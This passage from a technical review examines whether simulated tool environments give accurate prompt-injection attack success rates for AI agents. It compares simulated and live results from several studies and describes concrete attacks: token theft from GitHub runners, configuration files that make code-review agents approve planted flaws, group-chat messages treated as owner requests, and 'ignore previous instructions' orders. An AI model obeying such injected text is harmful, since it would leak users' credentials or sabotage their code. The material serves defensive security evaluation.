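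They tested seven models. The table gives the share of exact matches for GPT-5.4 and the range for all seven.

| Changes the call makes to the records | GPT-5.4, message correct | GPT-5.4, records correct | All seven models, records correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71% | 100% | 99–100% |
| 1 | 84% | 60% | 36–72% |
| 2 | 76% | 20% | 8–28% |
| 3 | 82% | 36% | 24–36% |
| 4 | 70% | 24% | 6–30% |
| 5 | 74% | 2% | 0–4% |
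| 6 | 74% | 8% | 0–8% |
| 7 to 12 | 74% | 26% | 4–28% |

GPT-5.4's messages are about as accurate for complicated calls as for simple ones, but its records are usually wrong once a call changes more than one thing. Record accuracy partly recovers at seven or more changes because of repetitive operations, such as blocking ten consecutive dates in a calendar. Overall, the models got the records right in 32.5% to 42.3% of cases, but these figures depend heavily on the mix of calls, three quarters of which change something.

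The agent cannot see many of these errors. For four of the models, including GPT-5.4, Liu and colleagues write that the message was still correct in 50–64% of failures involving three or more changes. Their tables imply higher shares, at least 61% for each of the four and at least 75% for GLM-5.

In individual cases, the simulated tools behaved differently from real ones. When a call marked a task as completed, DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already completed, although the records in the prompt listed it as in progress. The real code accepted a call that added three wildlife observations, but four models rejected it for invented reasons, such as invalid latitudes, although the latitudes were valid. DeepSeek-V3.2 also returned an analysis of two company shares when the call had requested one. When GPT-5.4 simulated a one-time password check, it predicted no changes to the records, so the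 password would have remained unused. A later attack that reused the password could succeed in the simulator but fail on the real service.

Exact matching also counts harmless differences as errors. Between 23% and 28% of the failures with three or more changes involved a time or an identifier that the code generates as it runs, which a model can't predict from the code alone. Claude Sonnet 4.6 matched only 15% of the messages for failed calls, mainly because it returned the error text without the structure around it. Most agents would understand either version. The researchers also warn that some of their groups are small, with as few as four cases at a given number of changes.

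### Code written from real calls

Wang, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-Persona*, tried to build tools that are as realistic as recorded traffic and keep records as reliably as code does. They set up test accounts on real applications, including Instagram and the office suite Lark, and made valid calls. A language model then altered these calls to provoke errors, using wrong data types, missing fields, out-of-range values and contradictory settings. A language model wrote a Python program for each tool from the recorded responses, and the programs store their changes in a shared file.

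To check the result, the researchers used 50 real calls to Lark's 14 tools, half of which had succeeded. Before each simulated call, they loaded the same records the real account had held, so any mismatch had to come from the tool's logic. The programs matched Lark on whether the call succeeded in 47 of the 50 (94%). A simulator built only from the documentation matched in 29 (58%). With only 50 calls, the 95% interval for the programs' accuracy is about 83% to 99%.

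The documentation-only simulator accepted 8 of the 25 calls that Lark had rejected and rejected 13 of the 25 that Lark had accepted. The programs made one and two such errors. Wang and colleagues attribute the wrongful rejections to invented constraints. They also found that the documentation-only simulator returned generic errors instead of Lark's own codes.

Loading the correct records makes this a fair test of the code, but a tester who simulates someone's account usually has to invent its contents. The test accounts also had working access tokens, and none of the four kinds of error covers a well-formed call that the account isn't allowed to make. A program written from such recordings may therefore let an agent do things that it couldn't do with a restricted account. Testers could reduce this problem by recording the same calls from an account with fewer permissions.

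### Scripts designed to be mispredicted

All these studies used more or less ordinary tool calls. *False Prophets* (Imgrund, Wimbauer and colleagues, 2026) instead used inputs that a simulator is likely to get wrong. It studied world models, which are trained to predict the result of an action, and considered an agent that uses one to predict what a command will do before running it. If an attacker can make a harmful command look harmless in the prediction, the agent may run it. In an attack test, the same wrong prediction would lead the test to clear a harmful command as safe.

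The researchers had a freely available language model write 700 short scripts, 100 for each of seven kinds of difficulty. They ran every script in an isolated Linux system with limits of 30 seconds and 512 megabytes of memory. They compared the results with the predictions of the smaller Qwen simulator and of Meta's Code World Model (CWM). The exit code is the number a program returns to show whether it succeeded. The percentages give the share of predictions that matched exactly.

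| What makes the script hard to predict | Qwen, exit code | Qwen, output | CWM, exit code | CWM, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading names or structure | 100% | 91% | 90% | 31% |
| Injected instructions | 100% | 96% | 99% | 55% |
| Heavy computation | 72% | 48% | 56% | 31% |
| Random or concurrent steps | 94% | 31% | 92% | 9% |
| Features that depend on the software version | 95% | 41% | 85% | 9% |
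| Networks, devices or the current time | 87% | 5% | 93% | 11% |
| Very long output | 87% | 25% | 26% | 16% |
| All scripts | 91% | 48% | 77% | 23% |

The Qwen simulator predicted 91% of exit codes correctly, but always predicting success would have been right 87% of the time, because 612 of the 700 scripts ran without an error. The simulator was correct for 97% of those 612 scripts, but for only 31% of the 13 that ended in an error and 49% of the 75 that ran out of time or memory. When Imgrund and colleagues extended the time limit to an hour, both models underestimated the running time in 95% of cases.

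The researchers distinguish errors that better training could fix from errors that no simulator can avoid. Training might help with misleading names, injected instructions and long outputs. But no program can predict the running time of every other program, and no model can determine whether a particular machine has a given network connection unless that information is supplied. In one example, both simulators reported a working connection that didn't exist.

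The AgentDojo researchers worried that an injection could fool the emulating model as well as the agent. The Qwen simulator mostly ignored injected instructions, although CWM obeyed them in the example described. The scripts weren't tuned to either model, so adaptive attacks might do better.

Some of the low scores exaggerate the problem, because if a script's output depends on which of several processes finishes first, even a second run on the same real machine might not match the first. *False Prophets* also has no matched set of ordinary scripts, so it shows where the simulators fail but not how much accuracy they lose because the scripts are adversarial.

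### Why ordinary accuracy may not hold under attack

A simulator's accuracy on ordinary inputs is an average over the calls its developers collected. If it always gets the same 2% of commands wrong, its accuracy is 98%, but it is wrong every time for an attacker who uses only those commands.

Attack tests tend to use such inputs even if nobody is trying to fool the simulator. Target commands make agents send data to strangers, read stored credentials or change security settings. Ordinary traffic contains few such calls, and training data that consists mostly of successful calls lacks many of the refusals that a real service would give.

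Automated attacks make emulator errors a bigger problem. A program that rewrites an injection until it succeeds in an emulator will also keep versions that succeed only because of an emulator error, such as accepting a payment that a real bank would refuse. The more versions the program tries, the more likely it is to find such an error. The highest attack success rate it reaches may then overstate the danger to a real system, even if the emulator is accurate on a random sample of calls.

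### From response errors to the attack success rate

Errors in an emulated tool's responses can change the attack success rate (ASR) in either direction. An invented file or confirmation raises it, while a wrongly rejected call, a response that doesn't reflect an earlier step, or an error message so vague that the agent gives up lowers it. An implausible response may also lead the agent to detect that it is in a simulation.

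Let p be the real ASR, u the share of failed attacks that the emulator records as successes, and v the share of successful attacks that it records as failures. The recorded ASR is then

p(1 − v) + (1 − p)u.

If the real ASR is 10%, u = 5% and v = 40%, the recorded rate is 6% + 4.5% = 10.5%. That is almost correct, but the emulator has missed 40% of the attacks that work, and 43% of the successes it records are false. When attacks rarely succeed, even a low rate of false successes can account for most of the recorded ones. With a real ASR of 1% and the same error rates, the recorded rate is about 5.6%, and nearly nine in ten recorded successes are false.

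These error rates apply to whole attacks, whereas most of the studies measure single responses. If each response has a 95% chance of being correct and errors are independent, a ten-step run has a 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being error-free. But errors may not be independent. A model may get every call to a particular tool wrong, which concentrates the errors in a few runs and leaves more of the others error-free. Depending on how the errors are distributed, an average accuracy of 95% could leave anywhere from 50% to 95% of ten-step runs error-free.

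Whether the records are right at the end of a run also depends on how many of its calls change them. In *EnvSimBench*, GPT-5.4 kept the records correct for all calls that changed nothing and for 60% of calls that made one change. A run with eight calls that changed nothing and two that made one change would have an average accuracy of 92% per step, but the records would be right at the end only 36% of the time, again assuming that errors are independent.

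Many errors have no effect on the attack. If the emulator gives a sent message the wrong time or identifier, the message has still gone to the attacker. An error usually doesn't matter if it comes after the attack has succeeded, and it may not matter if it affects only a part of the user's task that the attack doesn't touch. Suppose the emulator is 95% accurate at each step and only one in five errors can change the outcome. The chance of a decisive error is then 1% per step, and about 90% of ten-step runs have none. Many attacks also need fewer than ten steps. The data thefts in INJECAGENT take two tool calls, and at 95% accuracy both responses would be correct about 90% of the time.

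A single simulator error can decide whether an attack succeeds if it occurs in the response that allows or blocks the attack. A simulator with 99% overall accuracy could still get every permission check wrong. For attack testing, it would therefore be more useful to measure accuracy separately for calls that attempt the target commands, including those the real service refuses.

Which errors matter also depends on how the test is scored. If a script checks the final records, an error in those records can change the score even though the agent received the right messages. If a language model reads only the transcript, an invented confirmation may be enough to count as a success. Scoring only the agent's attempted calls avoids both problems, but an error in an earlier tool response can still influence which calls the agent makes.

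### What handwritten tools gain and leave out

Code avoids several of these problems. With fixed data and a fixed clock, the same call on the same records always produces the same result, so researchers can test two models or two defences under identical conditions. Neither the tools nor a script that checks the final records will follow injected instructions to report a success. If the code contains an error, someone can find and correct it for all later runs.

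Handwritten tools contain only what their developers thought to include. A handwritten mailbox may have no sending limits, warnings about outside recipients or restricted accounts, which makes attacks easier. It may also lack things that help attacks on real systems, such as a leftover access token. The checks have the same limitation. For example, AgentDojo's check looked only for an email and missed the calendar invitation.

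Omissions in code also affect the ASR differently from a language model's errors. An emulating model may lose a sent message in one run and keep it in the next, so repeated runs give some idea of how unreliable it is. A handwritten tool without a permission check omits it in every run, so the results look stable. More runs reduce the effect of random variation in the agent's behaviour but can't reveal the missing check. Comparing the tool with recorded calls to the real service can, if the recordings include a call that the service refused for lack of permission.

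## The same attacks run in simulators and on real systems

Running the same attacks in a simulator and on the real system shows directly how the simulator's errors change the results, but few researchers have done this. Isbarov and colleagues did it with agents that review code on GitHub. Other researchers have compared simulated and real outcomes without an attacker, or have simulated the model instead of its tools.

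### Ten attack tasks on live GitHub workflows

When an outsider proposes a change to a project's code, GitHub can run a script, called a workflow, on a temporary machine called a runner. In the workflows that Isbarov and colleagues tested, an agent reviews the proposed change or repairs a failed test. The agent reads whatever the outsider submitted, and the runner often holds an access token for the repository.

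The researchers wrote ten attack tasks for this setting and adapted them to AgentDojo, INJECAGENT and ToolEmu. Six of the tasks need something that exists only on a real runner. In one, the injected text tells the agent to read a settings file where GitHub's standard checkout step stores the access token. Three others look for credentials in temporary files or in the settings of running programs, and a fifth uses a command-line program that is already logged in. In the sixth, which needs no credential, the attacker's proposed change includes a configuration file that tells the agent to overlook a security flaw, and the harness loads this file as if the repository's owner had written it.

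In the simulators, the substitute command-line tool returns nothing or an error for these six tasks. The attack therefore fails even if the agent does exactly what the attacker asked, and the simulator wrongly counts the agent as safe.

By contrast, two tasks can succeed in simulation but fail on the real runner, so a simulated success is a false alarm. One tells the agent to print an access token held in an environment variable (a named setting that programs can read), and the other tells it to send data to an outside server. On the real runner, the sandbox removes the variable before the agent's commands can read it, and a network rule blocks the outgoing connection.

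The last two tasks are controls, which should have the same outcome in a simulator and on the runner. In one, the agent reads an ordinary file and reveals its contents. In the other, instructions hidden in a test log tell it to move a release tag, which marks a published version of the software, to different code.

Whether an attack works can also depend on the platform. Isbarov and colleagues describe a similar tag attack that worked in all five runs from the repository owner's account. When they repeated it from an outsider's copy of the repository, the workflow never started, because it first checks a field that GitHub leaves empty in that case. A simulator that begins with the agent already running would show a serious vulnerability that no outsider could use.

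The ten tasks, five Claude and Gemini models and two user tasks make 100 combinations. The researchers kept the 69 that all three simulators could run and that had a matching live result, and they call each one a channel. They ran each channel five times in each simulator and got the same verdict every time, so they count it once.

### Similar success rates from different attacks

Fourteen of the 69 channels succeeded in live workflows and 55 failed. The table compares these outcomes with each simulator's verdicts. The kappa values are calculated from the counts.

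| Simulator | Succeeds in both | False alarm | False clearance | Fails in both | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | 4 | 8 | 10 | 47 | 73.9% | 0.15 |
| INJECAGENT | 0 | 0 | 14 | 55 | 79.7% | 0 |
| ToolEmu | 0 | 0 | 14 | 55 | 79.7% | 0 |

AgentDojo predicted that 12 attacks would succeed, an attack success rate (ASR) of 17.4%, which is close to the real rate of 20.3%. Only four of those 12 attacks worked on GitHub. The two rates are close because the eight that failed were nearly offset by ten attacks that worked on GitHub after AgentDojo predicted they would fail.

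Twelve channels picked at random would include 2.4 of the 14 real successes on average, and four or more about one time in five. The result is only weak evidence that AgentDojo results predict which of these attacks work. AgentDojo missed 71% of the successful attacks, with a 95% interval of 45% to 88%. That interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the channels as independent when they share ten tasks and five models.

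INJECAGENT and ToolEmu predicted that every attack would fail. Because most attacks did fail on the live systems, these predictions were correct 79.7% of the time, more often than AgentDojo's. A program that labelled every attack harmless without running it would get the same score.

Kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance. If Pₒ is the observed agreement and Pₑ is the agreement expected from two unrelated sets of verdicts with the same totals, then

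κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ)/(1 − Pₑ).

*RAS-Eval* (Fu, Yuan and Wang, 2025) uses a kappa coefficient to check whether people and language models choose the same sequences of tool calls for a task. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

For AgentDojo, both verdicts would be "success" by chance in 0.174 × 0.203 = 3.5% of channels, and both would be "failure" in 0.826 × 0.797 = 65.8%. The agreement expected by chance is therefore 69.4%, and kappa is (0.739 − 0.694)/(1 − 0.694), or about 0.15, with an approximate 95% interval of −0.2 to 0.5. For the other two simulators, the observed agreement equals the agreement expected by chance, so kappa is zero.

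Kappa also depends on how often attacks succeed. If AgentDojo kept the same error rates but only 2% of the attacks worked on the real system, agreement would rise to 84% and kappa would fall to about 0.03. Testers should therefore report all four counts from a paired test, which they can also use to correct the simulator's ASR for similar attacks.

### How the choice of attacks affects the miss rate

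The 71% miss rate describes a set of attacks that the researchers chose to expose differences between simulators and GitHub. Let w be the share of successful attacks that need something the simulator lacks, and m the share of the other successful attacks that it misses. If it misses every attack of the first kind, its overall miss rate is

w + (1 − w)m.

If AgentDojo's ten misses were all attacks that needed a real runner, w is 10/14 and m is zero. If m stayed at zero and w were 5%, AgentDojo would miss only 5% of successful attacks. Ordinary injections that ask an email agent to forward a message may well have a low w, since a simulated mailbox has messages to forward. But nobody can determine w for a deployed system from the simulator alone.

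The false alarm rate also depends on the mix of attacks. AgentDojo's 14.5% (8 of 55) is a share of all live failures, though Isbarov and colleagues describe it as a share of attacks that the infrastructure blocks. The two blocked tasks, each run with five models and two user tasks, can account for at most 20 of those failures. The other 35 or more came from other tasks, some perhaps because the model ignored the injection. If all eight false alarms came from the blocked tasks, as the researchers' explanation implies, AgentDojo was wrong on at least 40% of the blocked attacks.

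The absence of the runner's files and settings can't fully explain why INJECAGENT and ToolEmu missed attacks, although the researchers attribute the misses to it. AgentDojo's simulated command line also lacks those files and settings, yet it found four attacks. By the researchers' description, those four must come from the control tasks, because the runner-dependent attacks always fail in simulation and the blocked ones always fail live. INJECAGENT and ToolEmu missed the same four.

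The wording of the attacks is one possible explanation. The researchers used a standard AgentDojo injection in AgentDojo and its closest equivalent in each of the other two. The way they adapted the tasks is another possible explanation. ToolEmu's emulating model might normally have invented a token for the agent to steal, but in this comparison the command-line tool returned nothing or an error. If a simulator never records a success, even on a control, there is no evidence that its version of the test can detect one.

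Isbarov and colleagues limit their claim to the simulators they evaluated. They note that these simulators weren't designed for code-review workflows, and that adding the runner's state to a simulator would narrow the gap. A tester could, for example, put a fake token in the simulated settings file. But the tester would first have to know that the real checkout step leaves a token in the settings file. The researchers learned this from live runs, after the sandbox and network rules had stopped three simpler attempts.

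### False clearance risk in a smart home

Security teams often want to know how likely an attack that works in a simulator is to work on a real system. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines a similar probability for smart-home agents, which control devices such as lights. It is the probability that an action that passes a test in simulation also passes on the real device. The study does not include attackers.

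For a scenario x and a property φ, such as "the light is off", let V_Q(x) be the simulator's verdict and V_T(x) the verdict on the real system. *SimVerity* defines verdict fidelity as the probability that the two agree,

VF = Pr[V_Q(x) = V_T(x)],

and false clearance risk as the probability that the real system fails after the simulator has passed it,

FCR = Pr[V_T(x) = fail | V_Q(x) = pass].

Both measures leave out cases where either side has no valid verdict. The researchers count these abstentions separately so that missing evidence isn't mistaken for agreement.

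AgentDojo cleared 57 of the GitHub channels, meaning that the attack failed in simulation. Ten of those attacks worked on real GitHub, so AgentDojo's false clearance risk is 10/57, or about 18%. Its miss rate of 71% is the same ten cases divided by the 14 attacks that worked. Before any simulation, a channel had a 20% chance of being vulnerable, so clearance by AgentDojo hardly reduced the risk. Clearance by INJECAGENT or ToolEmu didn't reduce it at all.

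The smart-home researchers ran matched trials in a simulator called SimuHome and on real lights, with a camera to check the result. They accepted the camera's evidence only after confirming that it could distinguish on from off. The simulator passed all 240 trials on every criterion, but the real lights gave four different results.

| Criterion | Simulator passes that failed on the real lights |
|---|---|
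| The command reports completion | 240 of 240 |
| The software reports the new state when the agent checks | 20 of 240 |
| The camera sees the new state when the agent checks | 42 of 240 |
| The light reaches the right state after settling | 0 of 240 |

All 42 failures the camera recorded involved turning a light off and checking within a quarter of a second. In some held-out trials, for example, an agent checked 0.1 seconds after sending the command. The software usually reported that the light was off while the camera still showed it on. All the lights eventually went off, so the false clearance risk was 17.5% for an immediate visual check and zero for a later one.

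Before comparing attack results from simulators and real systems, a tester has to decide which event counts as success and when to check for it. A payment that the agent has submitted may still be waiting for approval, and an email in the sent folder may never arrive.

*SimVerity* also tested whether a second simulator, S5-HES, would catch SimuHome's mistakes, by comparing both with 160 stored results from the real lights. S5-HES updates only every tenth of a second, so it could not assess the visual criterion in the 40 trials with the shortest delay. In the other 120, its results always matched SimuHome's, and both simulators passed 21 trials in which the camera had recorded a failure.

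Requiring both simulators to agree lowered the false clearance risk from 18.75% (30 of 160) to 17.5% (21 of 120). The reduction came entirely from dropping the 40 trials that the second simulator couldn't evaluate. Comparing two simulators can't reveal errors caused by a physical delay that both omit. Similarly, INJECAGENT and ToolEmu agreed on all 69 GitHub channels and missed all 14 attacks.

The risk also varied between sites and devices. At two other sites, an office and a second home, every tested pair passed on reported completion, reported state and settled effect. The relay-controlled lamps there report a new state only after the device has confirmed it. The cameras couldn't resolve differences under a second, so the researchers drew no conclusion about immediate visual effects there.

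Local measurements can still predict some failures. The researchers estimated failure rates by property, type of action and route through the system, and fixed these estimates before testing a route they had not measured on physical devices. In all 11 test sessions, the estimates beat a forecast based only on the route. But a lookup table of each device's past delays beat them in seven of the eight second-round sessions, where the researchers controlled the lighting. Both methods needed earlier measurements from the same home.

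Simulator runs are harder to pair with real ones when a live agent chooses its own actions. In one set of 32 trials, a planning agent took the expected action every time, while a ReAct agent did so in 23, acted differently in six and did nothing in three. If an agent follows an injection in the simulator but not on the real system, the tools may differ or the model may have made a different choice. Repeated runs in both settings help separate these causes.

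### Web agents tested in simulation and in a browser

In *AdvSim2Real*, Hashmi, Ranjan and colleagues (2026) paired simulated and real runs of web agents on 150 form-filling tasks. They first trained a small agent on ordinary tasks inside the simulator, a world model of web pages, and then trained it to resist injected instructions. They also rebuilt the task pages in Chromium, a real browser, but there they ran only the agents from before the resistance training, and without attacks.

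In the browser, a program checked each submitted form for the right values and for forbidden changes. Success by this strict measure rose from 25.6% for the untrained agent to 44.4% after the first stage of training. In the simulator, where a language model judged success, the same agents scored 74.9% and 79.3%. Training therefore raised success by about 19 points in the browser but only about four in the simulator.

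Intermediate versions of the agent also ranked differently in the simulator and the browser. After one round of training, the agent scored slightly higher in the simulator than after two rounds (78.0% against 77.1%, a difference small enough to be chance), but much lower in the browser (31.8% against 43.6%). A developer choosing between them from simulator scores alone could easily have chosen the version that did worse in the browser.

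Hashmi and colleagues also matched the outcomes by task and random seed.

| Outcome | Untrained agent | After three rounds of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|
| Succeeds in both | 23.1% | 42.9% |
| Succeeds only in the simulator | 51.8% | 36.4% |
| Succeeds only in the browser | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Fails in both | 22.7% | 19.1% |

When the simulator passed a run by the untrained agent, the matching browser run failed 69% of the time. This false clearance risk fell to 46% after training. These are failures at ordinary tasks, so they don't directly measure the attack success rate, but they show how much a simulator can overestimate what an agent accomplishes.

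The stricter scoring explains little of the gap. The simulator's language-model judge accepted 31% of the untrained agent's browser runs, compared with 26% under the strict check. The browser also rejected badly formed actions that the simulator accepted. The untrained agent produced at least one such action in 132 of its 450 browser runs, and the trained agent did so in 67.

All the results on resistance to attacks come from the simulator. The agent's completion rate against three attacking models that the researchers had trained rose from 48.1% before training to 57.5% after both stages of training. Its completion rate against Kimi-K3, a larger model not used in training, rose from 23.0% to 30.7%. The simulator may have changed some of these attacks, because it softens or drops implausible page changes. It displayed the injection that Kimi-K3 requested in only 72% to 81% of episodes.

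The attacks can't lower the completion rate by as many percentage points in the browser as they did in the simulator. In the simulator, the three trained attackers lowered the untrained agent's rate by 27 points, but in the browser that agent completed fewer than 26% of its tasks even without an attack. An attack might still ruin the same proportion of otherwise successful runs, but this would need testing in the browser.

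### Tools that can run in either mode

*RAS-Eval* has many of the parts needed for a larger paired test. All of its tools can run for real, and some also have a simulated version that keeps its records in memory. The simulated versions need no access tokens and have no network delays or errors. Fu and colleagues argue that real execution exposes more vulnerabilities, and they list 32 possible reasons for failure with real tools and 16 with simulated ones.

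The totals of 32 and 16 appear to count possible combinations of failures, not observed failures. The benchmark has six basic kinds of failure, one of which (making no tool call at all) can occur only alone. The other five can occur alone or together in 31 ways, which makes 32 in total. The simulation leaves out failures of the tools themselves, such as network errors, so only four kinds can combine and the total falls to 16. These totals don't measure how often tool failures occur or whether they change an attack's outcome.

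The study's headline attack success rate of 85.65% isn't broken down into matched rates for real and simulated tools. The attack tests used only one model, GLM4-Flash. An attack counts as successful if the agent calls the targeted tool and the tool's output contains what the attacker wanted. In some attacks, the tester replaces the tool's output with the attacker's text, so calling the tool may be enough to count as a success.

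In a later version of *RAS-Eval*, each tool's risk determines how it runs. Harmless services such as weather queries are real, stored records replace banks and hotels, and file operations run on an actual operating system inside a container. This makes tests safer and more realistic, but comparing simulated and real results would still require running the same attack on both versions of a tool.

### When the model itself is simulated

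The GitHub comparison used a real language model with simulated tools, whereas Pandey and Bhujang (2026), in *Poisoning the Watchtower*, simulated the model. They studied an assistant that reads security logs (records of network activity) and classifies each entry, summarises it or recommends a response. Attackers can write to these logs by sending traffic, for example by putting instructions in a web address. The assistant can't call tools, so attackers try only to make it overlook an intrusion.

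The researchers tested four kinds of injection against four levels of defence on the three tasks, for a total of 48 conditions with 120 malicious log entries each. They ran all 48 both with GPT-4o-mini and with a mock analyst, a program that makes reproducible decisions based on success rates from earlier research.

The mock analyst predicted the real model's behaviour poorly. A correlation of 1 would mean its predicted success rates rose and fell exactly in step with the real ones.

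| Task | Correlation with the real model | Mean error of the mock | Mean error if every prediction were zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification | 0.22 | 30 points | 13 points |
| Summary | 0.42 | 27 points | 26 points |
| Recommendation | 0.47 | 22 points | 13 points |

The last column is calculated from the reported success rates. On all three tasks, predicting that every attack would fail would have given a smaller average error than the mock did. A prediction that misses every successful attack can still score well on average error, as it can on agreement in the GitHub test. Each correlation covers only 16 conditions, and if those were a random sample, all three 95% intervals would include zero.

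The mock's largest reported error was for a direct order to ignore previous instructions. The mock predicted that, with no defence, this order would make 92% of malicious entries pass as harmless, but it never worked on GPT-4o-mini in the classification task. Pandey and Bhujang explain that they based the mock on older studies in which such orders worked. False claims of authority were the strongest attack on classification, succeeding 68% of the time, so someone relying on the mock could choose the wrong attack to defend against first.

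For summary attacks that imitate the log's own formatting, the mock predicted a 95% success rate without a defence, close to the real rate of 96%. But it underestimated how often these attacks succeed against defences. On the real system, they still succeeded 38% of the time when the model was limited to prewritten forms of summary.

These results cover one model and synthetic logs. The mock is also much simpler than a language model, so its errors don't measure how well one current model could predict another's response to an attack. Pandey and Bhujang recommend using such mocks to generate hypotheses and then testing those on the real model.

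## Attack tests on live agents under the tester's control

A live test deployment uses a real mailbox, chat service and language model. Its attack success rate (ASR) can still differ from a deployed system's, because the testers choose the attacks, the settings and the routes by which an attacker's text reaches the agent. Two live studies, LivePI and GitInject, found that the route can affect ASR as much as the choice of model.

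### Seven ways to reach one live agent

Zhao and colleagues attacked their live OpenClaw agent through seven surfaces, places where an outsider can leave text or code for it. Three are group chats on WhatsApp, Telegram and Slack. The others are the Gmail inbox, a to-do file on the agent's disk, a programming tutorial on a public web page (a GitHub Gist) and a public code repository. The attacker has five goals: to steal wallet files, turn off the machine's firewall and updates, run an untrusted script, forward an inbox summary, or transfer cryptocurrency.

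For the inbox, the file and the tutorial, the researchers combined each of the five goals with ten ways of presenting the attack, such as a forged approval record, which gave 50 cases per surface. They sent each chat group one direct message per goal, for 15 cases in all. The repository covers four of the five goals and contains code that pursues a goal as soon as the agent loads the code.

| Surface | Cases | Claude Opus 4.6 | Kimi K2.5 | GPT-5.3-Codex | GLM-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
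|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group chats | 15 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Email | 50 | 2% | 6% | 20% | 6% | 12% |
| To-do file | 50 | 0% | 12% | 34% | 50% | 30% |
| Code repository | 4 | 50% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Web tutorial | 50 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| All cases | 169 | 10.7% | 16.6% | 27.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |

These figures come from single runs, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that repeated runs would make the uncertainty clearer. Claude Opus 4.6's 2% for email is one success in 50, with an exact 95% interval of about 0.1% to 11%. The interval for GPT-5.3-Codex's 20% is 10% to 34%. Both intervals are probably too narrow, since the 50 cases share ten presentations and five goals. The repository row has only four cases, so four successes are compatible with a true rate as low as 40%, and two successes with anything from 7% to 93%. The researchers treat that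 row as a warning of serious failures, not as an estimate of how often they occur.

The user's request also differs between surfaces. For the to-do file, the user tells the agent to complete the items in order, so an item the attacker plants looks like part of the task. For email, the user asks the agent only to check recent messages and reply. This may help explain why GLM-5 followed half of the planted items but only 6% of the emails. It can't be the whole explanation, because the user also tells the agent to follow the tutorial's steps, and the tutorial attacks never worked on four of the five models.

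### Why every group-chat attack worked

The group-chat attacks succeeded even from an account that had never been paired with the agent and couldn't message it privately. Zhao and colleagues inspected the harness's code to find out why. A harness assigns a role to each piece of text it passes to the model. OpenClaw labels the contents of emails, files and web pages as tool results, but it labeled messages from anyone in a group as user messages. The model therefore received a stranger's message with the same label as a request from the agent's owner. OpenClaw reserves some tools for the owner, but it enforces this separately, and the restriction didn't prevent the attacks.

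The researchers call the label one main cause, but the chat attacks also differed from the email and file attacks in other ways. The chat attacks are plain orders to the agent, whereas the emails and files use the ten disguised presentations. The attacker can also start the agent by mentioning it in the group, without waiting for a request from the owner. A tester could isolate the label's effect by changing it to "tool result" and rerunning the same 15 cases.

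The mislabelling happens when the harness builds the prompt, before the agent calls any tool, so a simulator that ran OpenClaw's actual harness with an invented chat group could probably reproduce it. AgentDojo would miss it because its injections reach the model in tool outputs.

### How the mix of cases changes the total

Claude Opus 4.6's total of 10.7% is 18 successes in 169 cases. Fifteen of the 18 came from the group chats, which supply only 9% of the cases. Suppose that an agent running on this model receives attacks only by email and group chat, and that a share w of them comes through group chat. Its ASR is then

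w × 100% + (1 − w) × 2%.

The result is 25% with LivePI's own mix of 15 chat cases and 50 emails, 51% if the attacks are split evenly between chат and email, 3% if one in a hundred comes through a chat, and 2% if the agent belongs to no group. All four calculations use the same model and harness.

The mix also affects comparisons between models. GPT-5.3-Codex and GLM-5 have similar totals, 46 and 47 successes, but they rank in one order on email and the opposite order on the to-do file. An operator whose agent only reads email would learn little from the totals.

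Zhao and colleagues picked the ten attack presentations from a catalogue of 77 after pilot runs. If they favoured those that worked in the pilots, the measured rates are higher than a random selection would give. The rates could still be realistic, because a real attacker would also prefer text that works.

### The same attack by two routes

LivePI changes an attack's wording along with its surface, so it can't fully separate their effects. GitInject, the set of live GitHub tests that Isbarov and colleagues also compared with simulators, separates them more cleanly by delivering the same payload (the attacker's text) to a code-review agent by two routes.

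Attack text can reach the model in two ways. The first is through the description of a pull request (a proposed change to a project), which the harness includes in the review request. The second is through a configuration file inside the pull request. The harness loads this file as the project owner's instructions, as in one task of the simulator comparison. The workflow copies the pull request's files onto the machine before the agent starts, so the configuration file is already there when the Claude, Codex or Gemini coding tool looks for the particular filename it uses.

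For this comparison, the researchers tried to make the agent either leak a credential in a public comment or approve a change that contains a planted security flaw. A reviewer might overlook such a flaw, so the researchers also ran a control without the malicious file, and Claude reported the flaw. The table shows how many attacks succeeded on each model by either route. The first column also includes some attacks delivered in pull requests or in issues, which are reports that users post about a project.

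| Model | Pull request or issue text | Configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

The attack worked from the configuration file on seven models for both goals, which gives 14 comparisons with the pull request. It failed from the pull request in ten of them and worked in the other four. Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 resisted both routes, so with them included, the results differed by route in ten of 18 comparisons.

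In those ten cases, the model, the workflow and the attacker's aim stayed the same, so the difference comes from how the harness handles the two routes. For example, an instruction to reveal the Gemini API key failed in all five runs on each of the three Gemini models when it arrived in a pull request, but succeeded in all five when it arrived in a configuration file.

The model also matters when the route is fixed. Two Claude models obeyed both configuration files, while the newer Claude Opus 4.7 obeyed neither. Similarly, GPT-5 obeyed both and GPT-5.4 obeyed neither. But Gemini 3.1 Pro, the most capable Gemini model in the test, obeyed both files, so a newer model is not a reliable fix. Isbarov and colleagues don't know whether capability, training or system prompts explain the resistance, and two attacks per model are too few to establish a trend.

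The harness therefore determines how much authority the attacker's text appears to have, and whether the agent obeys text with that authority depends on the model. A simulator result for a model applies most directly to deployed systems whose harness presents the text in the same way. An AgentDojo result showing that a model ignores instructions in tool outputs is not evidence that it will ignore the same instructions in a configuration file or a group chat.

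### How much five runs can show

Isbarov and colleagues ran each attack five times. On GitHub the five runs always agreed, so every result is either 0 of 5 or 5 of 5. That looks decisive, but five runs can't rule out a substantial success rate. For no successes in n runs, the upper end of the 95% interval by the Wilson method, which the researchers use, is

z²/(n + z²), with z = 1.96.

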